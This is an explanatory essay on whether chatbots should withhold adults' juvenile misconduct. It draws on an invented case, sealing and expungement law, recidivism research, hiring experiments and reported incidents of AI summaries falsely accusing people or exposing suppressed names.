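# Should language models forget people's youthful misconduct?

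## The question, and how a chatbot comes to know about someone's past

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use large language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of existing text. These collections include news stories, court reports and social media posts, and many chatbots can also search the web while composing an answer. A user who asks about a named adult may therefore receive an account of something that person did, or was accused of doing, at 14 or 16. Many legal systems limit who may see such information, on the view that young people should have a chance to outgrow their misconduct. Whether chatbots should observe a similar limit is a question for moral philosophy, juvenile justice, data protection law and machine learning.

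The invented case of Dana Reed shows an ordinary form of the problem. In 2014, when Reed was 15, police arrested her for breaking into a school, and a local paper ran a short story that named her. In 2017 a court sealed her record, which closed the official file to the public while the state kept it. (The effect of such orders varies from place to place. Rips (2023) points out in *Off the Record* that even expungement, which sounds more final, does not always destroy the record.) Reed's order did not apply to the newspaper's website. In 2026 Reed is 27 and has applied for a job. The hiring manager asks a chatbot what there is to know about Dana Reed.

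Real employers look applicants up with search engines, social media and ChatGPT, according to *The Right to be Forgotten* (2025) by Unlock, a British charity for people with criminal records. In England and Wales, an employer needs an applicant's consent for an official criminal record check, but not to look up their name in a search engine or chatbot. One person told Unlock they had lost a job 15 years after a conviction because somebody at work had googled their name. It is harder to say how common it is for employers to use chatbots this way. In a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, 35% of hiring managers reported using AI for "background checks and verification", but that category could include anything from document-checking software to a question like the one about Reed.

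### Four kinds of youthful misconduct

"Youthful misconduct" means any offence, alleged offence or scandal from before a person turned 18, whether or not a court dealt with it. "Disclosure" means a model telling a user about a named person's youthful misconduct, whatever the source. These terms cover four kinds of case.

A court has sealed Reed's juvenile case so that the public can no longer see the file, but the newspaper had published her name three years earlier. Some countries try to prevent the name from being published at all. In English youth courts, reporting restrictions apply automatically to any child concerned in the proceedings, according to a guide to anonymity from YJLC (2022), a legal centre for children's cases. If Reed's hearing had been in one of those courts, a newspaper covering it would ordinarily have had to leave out her name.

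Some arrests lead to no finding of guilt, because the police drop the matter, the prosecutor drops the case or the court acquits. What is published about these cases is often worse than the truth. The charity Unlock notes that a newspaper may report the charge but never the acquittal. Even an article that reports the acquittal can harm the person. Unlock describes someone who was acquitted and asked Google to remove articles from its search results. Google removed the reports of the original charges as outdated but kept a later article that described the alleged offence and explained that the person had been acquitted, so anyone who searched could still find the accusation.

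A scandal at school or on social media, such as a cruel video, a leaked group chat or a widely repeated rumour about cheating, may never reach a court. There is then no court record to seal and no verdict to report. The evidence is largely posts by other teenagers, and no official is responsible for declaring the matter closed.

A notorious crime tried in public is the extreme case. In February 2025 a 15-year-old boy in Sheffield stabbed another boy to death at their school, and in August a Crown Court jury convicted him of murder. Press organisations made four written applications to lift the order protecting his anonymity, and the judge agreed, according to YJLC's *Crown Court Grants Exempting Direction in High-Profile Youth Murder Case*. The judge, who had the legal authority to decide, weighed the boy's youth against the public's interest in his name and allowed publication.

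A rule that suits one of these cases can work badly in another. If chatbots honoured sealing orders, Reed would have some protection, but the teenager in the leaked group chat would have none. If they withheld everything that anyone did before 18, they would also withhold a murderer's name that a judge had decided to release.

### How the news story gets into an answer

Reed's story can reach the hiring manager by way of the model's training, a web search or a document that the manager supplies.

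Training comes first. A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine which word the model will produce next. They start out more or less random. During training, software gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word (or fragment of a word, known as a token) with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's continuation is close to random, but after millions of sentences it is likely to be "right", "around" or "back".

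Much of the text comes from the open web. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. If a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, picks up the 2014 story about Reed, a filter may still remove it. OpenAI says it excludes paywalled sources and sites that aggregate personal information, filters the rest to reduce personal information, and removes duplicates. A free local newspaper is in neither excluded group, though its owner can put a notice on the site telling OpenAI's crawler not to copy it. Filters also miss a good deal of personal information. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4,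 a widely used training set that its makers had already filtered.

If the story survives, training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to predict the words that follow "Dana Reed". A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. The model contains no file of the article, which fits OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of the texts they learn from, but it may still be able to reproduce the content. Zhang and colleagues found it easy to get models to reproduce personal data, sometimes without asking for it, and OpenAI acknowledges that answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet. Repetition seems to matter most. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that in tests on 15 models, memorization rose with a person's presence on the web and with the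 size of the model. One short story in a small paper may well leave nothing that a user could extract, but copies on a dozen other sites would make extraction more likely.

The sealing order doesn't help Reed here. Local papers report arrests but hardly ever report that a court sealed the record three years later, so the training text is likely to include her arrest but not the sealing. After training, the model's weights don't change until the company trains it again.

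With retrieval, the chatbot's software may respond to the hiring manager's question by sending a query to a search engine, fetching some of the pages it finds and adding their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then composes an answer from that text, and its weights do not change. A single copy of the story is enough if the page is still online and the search engine returns it for Reed's name. A model that learned nothing about her in training can therefore report her arrest within seconds of the page being fetched. The software can also fetch a page about a different Dana Reed, and the model can then attribute that person's past to the applicant.

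The hiring manager can also supply the story directly by attaching a file, such as a scan of the old newspaper page or a background report that an agency compiled before 2017. Unlock knows of one employer who searched professional legal databases to find out whether applicants had ever been to court. Such an employer could paste the results into a chatbot and ask for a summary. The text enters the model's input just as a fetched web page does. Cleaning the training data or persuading the newspaper to take down its story would not prevent this.

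A single answer can combine these routes, and a reader cannot always tell them apart. Links to sources suggest retrieval, but a sentence followed by a link may still contain material that comes from the model's weights or is fabricated.

### An answer is not a list of links

Search engines have been turning up old arrests for a quarter of a century, but a chatbot can report them with less context. On a page of search results, the hiring manager would see a headline, the name of a newspaper and quite possibly the date, 2014. If they opened the page, they would find that the Dana Reed in the story was 15. A chatbot might tell them only that Reed has worked in logistics since 2021 and has an arrest for burglary. That would be accurate, but it would leave out her age, the year of the arrest and everything that happened afterwards.

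A regional court in Munich drew much the same distinction in 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) recounts the court's reasoning that an overview reorganises its sources into a new narrative and can contain assertions that none of the cited pages make. Google argued that users could follow the links and check the sources. The judges rejected this because the overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. It concerned false claims about companies, so it does not settle what should happen to a true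 claim about a person's adolescence, but the court's description of an overview applies in both cases.

The worst errors come from merging sources. In the Munich case, one of the cited sources was a law firm's warning notice about a different company. UTS (2026) also describes an illustrator in Sydney who drew a picture for a newspaper story about the killing of a child decades earlier. The newspaper credited the illustrator, and Google's summary then presented the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Similarly, ChatGPT presented a journalist who had spent years reporting from the courts as the criminal in the cases he had covered, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A list of links would have shown the same names on the same screen without asserting any connection between them.

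Chatbots also bring up things the user didn't ask about. A Norwegian man only asked ChatGPT who he was, and it gave him a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) describes the complaint that followed. The difference from search is one of degree, since searching for a name alone can also bring up an old arrest, but the search user has to choose to open the page, while the chatbot user gets the arrest as part of the reply.

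Reed also cannot easily find out what the hiring manager read. Word choice in these systems involves some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT identical questions about a dead chemistry professor in two separate conversations and got two different accounts, both inaccurate. Reed could ask about herself ten times, see nothing alarming, and still have lost the job because the hiring manager got a different answer.

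### What has happened so far

There appears to be no documented case, at least in English-language sources, of a chatbot disclosing a real person's true juvenile record. Such cases may go unreported, though, because chatbot conversations are private, employers rarely tell rejected applicants what raised their doubts, and people with sealed records have good reason to avoid publicity.

The closest real case comes from New Zealand, where courts can forbid publication of a defendant's name. RNZ's *Google's AI has been breaching New Zealand court name suppressions* (2025) found that AI Overviews and a related search feature had displayed suppressed names. This shows that an AI summary can display a fact that a court has ordered people not to publish. RNZ could give only one example, an adult politician whose suppression had since lapsed, because naming anyone else would have breached a suppression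 order. Reporters looking into a sealed juvenile case could face a similar obstacle.

Most of the documented harm has come from false accusations. A Canadian musician lost a concert booking after an AI Overview wrongly identified him as a sex offender, according to a CBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Wrongly Accused a Musician of Being a Sex Offender*. In a lawsuit covered by Mediaite's *Lawsuit Accuses Google’s AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed*, an American activist alleges that Google's AI linked him to a murder case from when he was two years old. Deleting every trace of Reed's school break-in from a model would not prevent it from generating a false claim that she committed some other offence, and the hiring manager would have no way to tell that claim from a true one.

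### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about cases like Reed's tend to mix three questions. The moral question is whether the model should reveal the events of 2014 to the hiring manager. The legal question is whether any law requires the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, to prevent this. The technical question is whether the operator can prevent it, and whether anyone can check that the prevention works.

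The answers may differ. OpenAI lets people ask it to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lists factors including the age of the information, the outcome of any proceedings and whether the person was a child at the time. Reed would have a respectable case on all three, although the company weighs them against the public interest and may refuse. Even if it agreed, the newspaper's page would stay online and search engines would still find it, as OpenAI warns. Only testing could show whether ChatGPT would then withhold the information however the question was worded.

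The law may also demand more than engineers can do. In 2024 the privacy group Noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for someone. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, heise online reports. Even if this was true, a technical limit does not show that the law demanded any less.

People also slide between the moral and technical questions in casual argument. The fact that something is public is at most one moral consideration, but people say "It's public anyway" as though that settled the whole matter. Even that consideration is contestable if the only public trace is a twelve-year-old page that nobody reads. "You can't make a model forget" is a technical claim, and even if it is true, an operator might still use a filter to keep the fact out of answers. The moral question has to come first, since nobody can design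 a test for improper disclosure before deciding which disclosures are improper.

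## The moral argument for letting youthful misconduct fade, premise by premise

People who think a chatbot should withhold the arrest of the invented Dana Reed tend to rely on some version of this argument:

1. Minors are less blameworthy than adults who do the same things, and more likely to change.
2. An old juvenile act is therefore weak evidence about the adult.
3. Disclosure still costs the adult work, housing and standing.
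4. A cost that outlasts the penalty needs a justification.
5. In most cases no justification is available.

So a model should normally not disclose youthful misconduct.

Parts of the argument depend on facts about change, risk and harm, and researchers have gathered evidence on all three. Studies can't settle the moral questions of how much blame young people deserve and what could justify lasting harm to them.

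### Blame and change in adolescence

The best-known defence of the claim about blame comes from *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that no state may execute a person for a crime committed before the age of 18. At 17, Christopher Simmons broke into a woman's home in Missouri with a younger friend, bound her and murdered her by throwing her from a railway bridge. He had assured his friends that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. The trial judge sentenced him to death.

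Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on three differences between minors and adults. Minors are more reckless, they are more open to pressure from others and less able to escape a bad environment, and their characters are less settled. Recklessness and outside pressure reduce blame, and a less settled character makes the act a poorer guide to what the person will be like later. Kennedy also wrote that "from a moral standpoint" it would be misguided to equate a minor's failings with an adult's, a remark highlighted by the Campaign for the Fair Sentencing of Youth, an advocacy group.

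Seven years later, in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles. The ruling covered two cases, both about boys who were 14 at the time of the killings. The majority opinion cites research that only a fairly small proportion of adolescents who break the law develop lasting patterns of problem behaviour. It adds that nothing it says about young people is "crime-specific". That matters for Reed, since it would be odd if immaturity reduced the blame for a murder but not for breaking into a school.

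These rulings limit what a state may do to a young offender, but they do not address what a newspaper, an employer or a chatbot may say about one. The U.S. Supreme Court has also retreated somewhat. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the majority allowed life without parole for juveniles who kill, provided the sentence is not mandatory. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that this "guts" *Miller*. But the dispute was about what a judge must decide before sentencing, and the reasons for thinking teenagers less blameworthy do not depend on it.

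A better objection is that teenagers differ in maturity. In her *Roper* dissent, reproduced by the O'Connor Institute, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that adolescents as a class are less culpable than adults, but she thought at least some 17-year-old murderers were mature enough to deserve the death penalty. Kennedy replied that even expert psychologists struggle to tell passing immaturity from lasting corruption, and that psychiatric rules forbid diagnosing anyone under 18 with antisocial personality disorder. A hiring manager with a two-sentence summary is much less able to tell the difference than a psychiatrist. But unlike a teenager facing a jury, Reed has had twelve years to show what she would become, and her conduct in those years, if known, is much better evidence than the break-in.

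A reader who is told someone's age may not make allowances for it. The prosecutor at Simmons's trial told the jury that his being 17 was "scary" and the opposite of mitigating. A hiring manager who learns that Reed was 15 might likewise count her age against her, as a sign that she started early.

Criminologists have found some support for that suspicion. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) review research showing that offending peaks in the late teens and early adulthood and then declines steadily, a pattern known as the age–crime curve. They also report that people who start young tend to have longer and more serious criminal careers. So although most young offenders stop, an early start is still a bad sign as long as nobody knows whether a particular person has stopped.

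### How long an old arrest predicts a new one

Blumstein and Nakamura wanted to know how long someone with an arrest must stay out of trouble before the arrest loses its predictive value. They obtained records for more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980, covering the next 27 years. At the time, New York treated 16-year-olds as adults, so the data include some people close to Reed's age.

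Their measure is the hazard, which is the probability of a new arrest in a given year among people who have had none until then:

hazard in year *t* = people with a new arrest in year *t* ÷ people with no new arrest before year *t*

If 600 people have gone four years without an arrest and police arrest 60 of them in the fifth, the hazard for that year is 10%. Blumstein and Nakamura compared each year's hazard with the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The hazard starts much higher than the general rate, falls quickly and eventually drops below it. The table gives the number of years each group took to reach that point.

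| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The closest figure for Reed is 4.9 years, for burglary at 16. She was 15, and people who start younger take longer, so she might have needed a little more time. If she has had no arrest since 2014, she passed that point years ago. The National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment* (2011), a US government summary of the research, concludes that an employer should then stop treating the record as relevant.

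This comparison is lenient, however. The general population includes people the police arrested last month. The general rate also counts arrests, not people, so someone arrested four times in a year adds four to the total. Both features raise the rate that a former offender's risk has to fall below, and so shorten the time it takes to get there.

An employer choosing between two applicants may care more about how Reed's risk compares with that of someone who has never been arrested. That gap narrows but never quite closes, even after 20 years. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked when it becomes small enough to tolerate. For people first arrested at 18, the risk came within five percentage points of the never-arrested group's after 4.8 years for property crimes and 8.0 years for violent ones. A stricter employer would have to wait longer, and five points is a generous allowance, since the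 never-arrested group's own risk was below 3% a year at age 16 and lower at older ages.

The estimates have other weaknesses. The researchers could not see arrests in other states, which makes the waiting times too short. They also had no data on people whose only arrests had been sealed by a court. Those people were probably less likely to reoffend, so leaving them out makes the times too long. The whole sample also comes from one state and one year. A New Jersey study that they cite is more reassuring. It followed 962 convicted felons, and among those who stayed crime-free for ten years, only 3.3% had a new conviction in the following ten.

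So the "therefore" in premise 2 doesn't follow as stated. Youth reduces blame, but risk falls with time without further offending, and a 16-year-old burglar needs more of that time than a 20-year-old does. A break-in last spring by someone who has just turned 18 may be good evidence about that person. The premise should be that an old juvenile act followed by years without another is weak evidence about the adult.

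A chatbot often can't tell whether those years were clean. Finding no later news stories about Reed is some evidence that she stayed out of trouble, but local papers don't report most minor arrests. The research also covers only arrests. Nobody appears to have estimated how long a cruel video made at 15 predicts cruelty, or how long cheating at school predicts dishonesty at work. For scandals that never reached the police, the premise therefore rests on analogy and common experience.

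### What a record costs an applicant

The sociologist Devah Pager tested the effect of a criminal record by sending people to apply for real jobs (*The Mark of a Criminal Record*, 2003). Between June and December 2001, four 23-year-old male college students, in one white pair and one Black pair, applied for entry-level work in and around Milwaukee. Both men in a pair applied to the same employers with equivalent qualifications, but one claimed a felony conviction for possessing cocaine with intent to sell it, and 18 months in prison. They swapped roles every week so that personal differences would not distort the result. If the application form had no question about convictions, the man with the supposed record listed a job he had done in prison and gave his parole officer as a reference.

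The white pair approached 150 employers and the Black pair 200. Employers called back 34% of the white applicants without a record and 17% of those with one. They called back only 14% of the Black applicants without a record. A working-paper version by Pager reports that a record reduced callbacks for Black applicants by 64%, which implies a callback rate of about 5%. The penalty therefore seemed larger for Black applicants, but the difference between the two penalties was not statistically significant across the whole sample.

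Pager measured the effect of a recent adult felony with a prison term, which is much more alarming than a twelve-year-old arrest, so we can't use the results to estimate how many callbacks Reed would lose. Still, employers in surveys are warier of property crimes than of drug crimes, and callbacks in the Milwaukee study fell by half even though Wisconsin had a law against rejecting applicants for convictions unrelated to the job.

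An older experiment that Pager describes is closer to the case of an arrest without a conviction. In 1962 Richard Schwartz and Jerome Skolnick sent employers fictional applications for an unskilled hotel job. Some applicants had been convicted of assault, some had been tried and acquitted, and some had an acquittal backed by a letter from the judge. Employers were less likely to consider any of these applicants, even those with the judge's letter, than one with no record. The experiment covered only one kind of job and is more than sixty years old, but it gives reason to doubt that a chatbot can make an old accusation harmless by adding that the person was cleared.

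The evidence is thinner for housing and standing. Rips lists public housing, college admission and professional licensing among the places where juvenile records cause trouble, drawing mostly on legal scholarship and advocacy reports. This evidence is enough to expect harm there, but not to estimate how much.

### Costs that outlast the penalty

An employer who turns Reed down is not punishing her, and employers turn people down all the time without owing them an explanation. So why should a disadvantage that outlasts the penalty need a justification?

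The harm needs a justification partly because someone has chosen to cause it. A chatbot's operator decides whether its answers will include old arrests, and it is fair to ask anyone who knowingly spreads damaging information about another person for a reason. The demand is stronger in Reed's case because a court has already decided that the public consequences of her arrest should end. Where no court was involved, as with a leaked group chat, the premise has to rest on the more general idea that people should not suffer indefinitely for what they did at 15.

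Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam Mann (2026) offer the fullest recent defence of that idea in *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice*. They focus mainly on predictive systems in criminal justice, such as software that scores a person's risk of reoffending, but much of their reasoning also applies to a language model's answer about a named person. The problem, which they call the "eternal data present", is that digital records keep old acts available at almost no cost and AI systems keep drawing conclusions from them, so a statement about 2008 gradually becomes a belief about today. The record may be accurate and still mislead about who the person is now.

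Their explanation of why this is wrong starts from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Near the end of the book, a wrongdoer confesses to someone who has been sitting in judgment, expecting the judge to admit to being fallible too. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls this refusal the hard heart. He regards the judge as a hypocrite, because judging is itself an act, done from a limited point of view. Forgiveness comes when the judge stops pretending to be pure and stops treating the deed as the whole truth about the person, though the wrongdoer remains responsible for it throughout.

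They also draw on Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* for a different worry. Nobody can undo an action, so without forgiveness a person would be "confined to one single deed" and its consequences for ever. Revenge makes this worse because each act of revenge provokes another, and the original wrong continues to shape events. Arendt thinks forgiveness and punishment can both interrupt this sequence, and she treats punishment as an alternative to forgiveness, not its opposite. She also thinks some offences can be neither forgiven nor punished.

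Hegel warns that a deed can come to define who someone is, and Arendt that it can go on determining what happens to them. Fenwick and colleagues argue that digital systems combine the two dangers. When a risk score labels a person dangerous, they are watched more closely, which produces new records that seem to confirm the label. Something similar could happen with jobs. Pager notes that steady work is among the strongest predictors of giving up crime, so a disclosure that keeps someone out of work could contribute to the reoffending the employer feared.

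To counter this, Fenwick and colleagues propose a "right to remain unfinished", under which no record, profile or computer model should conclusively determine who a person is or may become. Four more specific rights would put it into practice.

A right to limits on the weight of older records would make an offence count for less as years pass, and the institution would have to explain why it still matters. The proposal includes no formula for this, because offences and settings differ. A right to re-evaluation would let a person accept that a record is accurate but contest what it means now, by pointing to work, education or treatment since the offence. It would guarantee a new review, but not a favourable result.

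The other two rights would apply without the person having to ask. Under a right to have inferences reassessed, a conclusion such as "high risk" would expire unless someone renewed it in light of later conduct, and it could not pass into other systems unexamined. A right to time limits on use would go further and bar any use of a record in certain decisions after a set period, although the record would stay in the archive. In the United States, companies that sell background checks are already barred from reporting arrests more than seven years old, according to Blumstein and Nakamura. Such a company would have had to drop Reed's arrest in 2021.

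### Forgiving, forgetting and the reader who is a stranger

None of the four rights requires deleting anything. Fenwick and colleagues distinguish forgiveness from forgetting, because a person can only forgive a wrong that they remember and still regard as a wrong. Forgiveness also differs from exoneration, since someone who was wrongly convicted needs the record corrected, not forgiveness. The legal scholar Jenny Roberts, whom Rips cites, similarly objects to the language of forgiveness because many arrests never lead to a conviction, and some are for things like sleeping in a cardboard box.

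In *Delete* (2009), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues for deletion. For most of history, he argues, people forgot by default and had to make an effort to preserve anything, but cheap digital storage has reversed this. His best-known remedy is an expiry date for stored information, after which a computer would erase it. Once the information is gone, the people who might have judged someone by it don't need to be generous or well informed about reoffending rates. Deletion removes the line that a hiring manager would misread, but it also removes evidence that a victim, a court or a historian might need, and it cannot be reversed if someone later finds a good use for the record. Keeping the record but giving it less weight avoids these losses, though it works only if the person making the decision actually gives it less weight.

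A parole board can do that because it has a file, a procedure and a duty to give reasons, and a rule can require it to discount a conviction from ten years ago. The hiring manager who asks a chatbot about Reed has none of these. Fenwick and colleagues count it in favour of algorithms that engineers can build a model whose classifications expire, whereas nobody can make a human judge stop weighing what she remembers. But a person reads the chatbot's answer, and once the manager has read about the arrest, no software setting can reduce its influence.

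The chatbot could add context, such as Reed's age, the year and the absence of any later trouble, and some readers would give the arrest less weight as a result. A few of Pager's employers preferred applicants just out of prison because they expected them to work harder. But most showed little interest in context. In 350 tests, only four employers checked a reference, although the applicants had supplied references who could vouch for them. Testers often noticed the mood change as soon as an employer glanced at the answer about convictions. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager, Western and Sugie 2009) stresses how much applicants gain by building rapport with an employer, and how much harder a criminal record makes this. A chatbot can tell the manager about the arrest before Reed has had a chance to build any rapport.

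The philosophers also assume that the wrongdoer and the forgiver meet. Hegel's scene begins with the wrongdoer confessing, but a chatbot that discloses Reed's misconduct takes away her chance to tell the story herself. Arendt wrote that people forgive what someone did for the sake of the person who did it. A stranger reading a summary knows almost nothing about that person beyond what they did.

For a reader like this, reducing the weight of the record is probably not enough. The right to time limits on use comes closest to what Reed needs, if it binds the system supplying the information as well as the person receiving it. Wisconsin's law bound the employers, and Pager still found that a record halved white applicants' callbacks. If the chatbot left the arrest out of its answer to a general question about Reed, the newspaper could keep its page and the court could keep its sealed file. The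 omission would keep the record from someone who is in no position to forgive Reed, without deleting the record or amounting to forgiveness in Hegel's sense.

### Is there usually a justification?

The last premise holds that in most cases nothing justifies the continuing cost. Its critics think they can name several things that do.

One objection is that expungement is dishonest. Rips traces it to a 1970 article by two probation officers, Bernard Kogon and Donald Loughery, who complained that expungement "institutionalizes a lie". Later critics have pointed to states where a person with an expunged conviction may legally answer "no" when asked about it. The objection is a good reason for a chatbot not to tell the manager, falsely, that Reed had never been arrested. Leaving the arrest out of a general description is different, because every biography leaves out most of a life. The case is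 harder if the manager asks outright whether Reed has an arrest record, because a refusal to answer can sound like a yes.

There is also a concern about free expression. A law that forced companies to suppress accurate information might well be unconstitutional in the United States. An operator that chooses such a policy censors nobody, and the newspaper remains free to publish. But a few companies would then shape what millions of people learn about one another, and readers cannot correct for omissions they do not know about. Publishing the policy would partly answer this objection, but those companies would still have a great deal of power.

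Concealment can also hurt people who have nothing to conceal. Kogon and Loughery feared that employers who saw a gap would imagine something worse than the truth. Economists worry more specifically about statistical discrimination, in which employers who cannot see individual records may reject applicants from groups they associate with crime. On three occasions, employers asked Pager's Black testers about criminal history before they had applied, but employers never asked the white testers. Pager thought the benefits of suppressing irrelevant records might still outweigh this harm, but left the matter open. This is perhaps the most awkward objection for anyone who supports withholding records as a matter of fairness, because withholding them may harm young Black men who have no record at all.

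Victims have claims too. Fenwick and colleagues say that nobody should use appeals to forgiveness to tell victims to be silent or to put up with repeated abuse. A rule about what chatbots tell strangers would not stop victims from speaking, publishing or giving evidence, but it could make what they say harder to find, which is a loss to those who want others to know. Other victims may want less attention. The target of a cruel video made at school may want the story to disappear even more than its maker does, since any full account is likely to include the victim.

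Some old offences bear directly on the decision at hand. Fenwick and colleagues accept that conduct may stay relevant for a long time when the new situation involves a closely related risk, especially to vulnerable people. Reed's break-in might matter a little for a job that involves holding a school's keys, and hardly at all for one in a warehouse. The usual reply is that many sensitive jobs already require official checks, which have rules about what they may reveal and are less likely than a chatbot to confuse Reed with a namesake. That reply works well for schools and care homes, but less well for a parent hiring a babysitter informally, who may have no official check to turn to. The statistics are of limited help. Blumstein and Nakamura left murder out of their analysis, so their waiting times don't apply to it. For sexual offences, which many people regard as the clearest case for disclosure,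 Rips cites research finding that those who commit them in childhood are unlikely to offend again.

Powerful people can use privacy to escape scrutiny, and Fenwick and colleagues allow that public exposure is sometimes the only way to hold them to account. A politician who did something cruel at 15 was no less immature than anyone else of that age, so the points about blame and prediction still apply. But exposure may be justified because voters are deciding whether to give this person power over them. They may reasonably want to judge an old act for themselves, particularly if the politician has lied about it or used influence to hide it. An applicant for a warehouse job has no comparable power, and she is not a public figure just because a local paper once printed her name.

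Finally, the historical record matters because researchers need juvenile arrest data to measure racial disparities and find out whether policies work. Rips shows that destroying files can distort those figures. She proposes cutting the link between the record and the individual while keeping the information about what police and courts did. A historian of juvenile arrests in Reed's county could use Reed's case without her name, but the biographer of a head of state or the historian of a notorious murder trial usually needs the name.

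## What sealing and expungement erase, and what they leave

In the invented case of Dana Reed, a court sealed her arrest file in 2017. In most places, that decision doesn't settle what a chatbot may say about her in 2026, because laws on clearing records mainly bind the officials who hold them, and the newspaper's story about her arrest was never an official record.

Sealing and expungement laws differ in who may still see the record and whether the person may deny that the event took place. They go by several names, which don't reliably show what each law does.

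Juvenile confidentiality automatically closes young people's files, and often their hearings, from the start. Sealing, as in Reed's case, closes a file later, and expungement destroys it or has the law treat it as if it did not exist. A pardon is official forgiveness, usually from a governor, a head of state or a board. It lifts legal penalties but normally leaves the record in place. In England and Wales, a conviction becomes "spent" after a set period, after which the person no longer has to mention it to most employers. The table shows what each measure usually erases and what it leaves.

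| Measure | Who may still see the record? | May the person deny the event? |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile confidentiality | The court, the police, the lawyers and the family | Usually no special right to |
| Sealing | Officials, for purposes that the law lists | Often |
| Expungement | Nobody if officials destroy it; otherwise a few officials | Usually |
| Pardon | Usually anyone who could see it before | Usually not |
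| Spent conviction | Courts, police and employers filling certain sensitive jobs | Yes, except for those jobs |

Local law can change any of these answers. In Connecticut, for example, a pardon also requires the state to destroy its records of the case. California calls its procedure sealing, but California's *Welfare and Institutions Code* (2023) treats the sealed proceedings as never having occurred, and the person may answer any inquiry on that basis. The court also normally destroys the file eventually. For a young person accused of a crime, this happens when they turn 38, which for Reed would be in 2037.

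In English law, people may still have to disclose a childhood conviction after it is "spent". According to Russell Webster's blog on British criminal justice, they must disclose any childhood prison sentence for ever, however short, as well as any offence on a specified list. The list includes arson, which can mean setting light to a waste-paper basket. The UK government published a plan for youth justice in *Cutting youth crime, changing young lives* (2026), and its *Youth justice overhaul to keep streets safer* promised a consultation by the end of the year on whether to end lifelong disclosure for childhood offences.

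### Whom a sealing order binds

Suppose Reed lives in California. She could ask the juvenile court to seal her records at any time after turning 18. The judge would have to find that she was rehabilitated and had no later conviction for a felony or for a misdemeanour involving "moral turpitude" (roughly, dishonesty or depravity). She might not need to ask, because section 786 of the California Code requires the court to seal most cases when a young person satisfactorily completes probation.

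After granting a petition, the court sends a copy of the order to each agency and official named in it. Each must seal its records and confirm to the court that it has. Prosecutors may reopen a sealed file when deciding how to charge a later felony if the earlier offence was among the most serious and the person was at least 14. Courts cannot seal some records of offences that require registration as a sex offender.

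The process can go wrong even inside government. EBCLC (2025), a community law centre in California, warns that the paperwork sometimes does not reach everyone who should receive it, which leaves the record only partly sealed. James Greiner, a Harvard law professor quoted in NIJ's *Expungement* (2022), objects to the phrase "criminal record" because as many as eight agencies may each hold different information on computer systems that cannot exchange data.

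The private copies are harder still to reach. The dates below fill in Reed's story and are as invented as she is.

| Year | What happens | Does the sealing order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Police and the juvenile court open files on Reed | Yes, from 2017 |
| 2014 | The local paper publishes its story online | No |
| 2015 | A crawler copies the story into a public archive of web pages | No |
| 2016 | A background-check company saves the story in a file on Reed | No, though other laws limit what it may report |
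| 2017 | The court seals the official files | |
| 2025 | An AI company trains a model on the archive, including the 2015 copy | No |
| 2026 | The hiring manager asks a chatbot about Reed | No |

By the time the judge signed the order, at least three private organisations had the story, and the court had no reason to know about two of them. Eight years after the record was sealed, the AI company trained its model on a copy made two years before the sealing. Even if the newspaper had deleted its page in 2017, the archive could still have kept the text.

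A court could in principle notify AI companies whenever it sealed a case. But the notices would give private firms a list of people with newly sealed records, and a leak of that list would do more damage than most old news stories do.

### Why the newspaper may keep its story

Reed might try to remove the source of the copies by arguing that the story became false when the law declared that the proceedings had never occurred. Lorraine Martin made this argument in Connecticut after her 2010 arrest on drug charges, which local news outlets had reported accurately. Prosecutors later dropped the case, the state erased its records, and its erasure law entitled her to swear that she had never been arrested. She asked the outlets to take the stories down and sued when they refused, as law professor Eric Goldman recounts in his blog post *Reports on Expunged Arrest Can't Be Erased From the Internet*.

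A federal appeals court ruled against Martin in *Martin v. Hearst* (2015). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Statute allowing 'erasure' of arrest records doesn't require newspapers to erase news* (2015) reprints long passages of the opinion. The judges accepted that the law gave her the legal status of someone who had never been arrested and required the state to erase certain records. But they wrote that the law "does not and cannot undo historical facts". Police had arrested her, so a report of the arrest remained true, and truth is a complete defence to a defamation claim.

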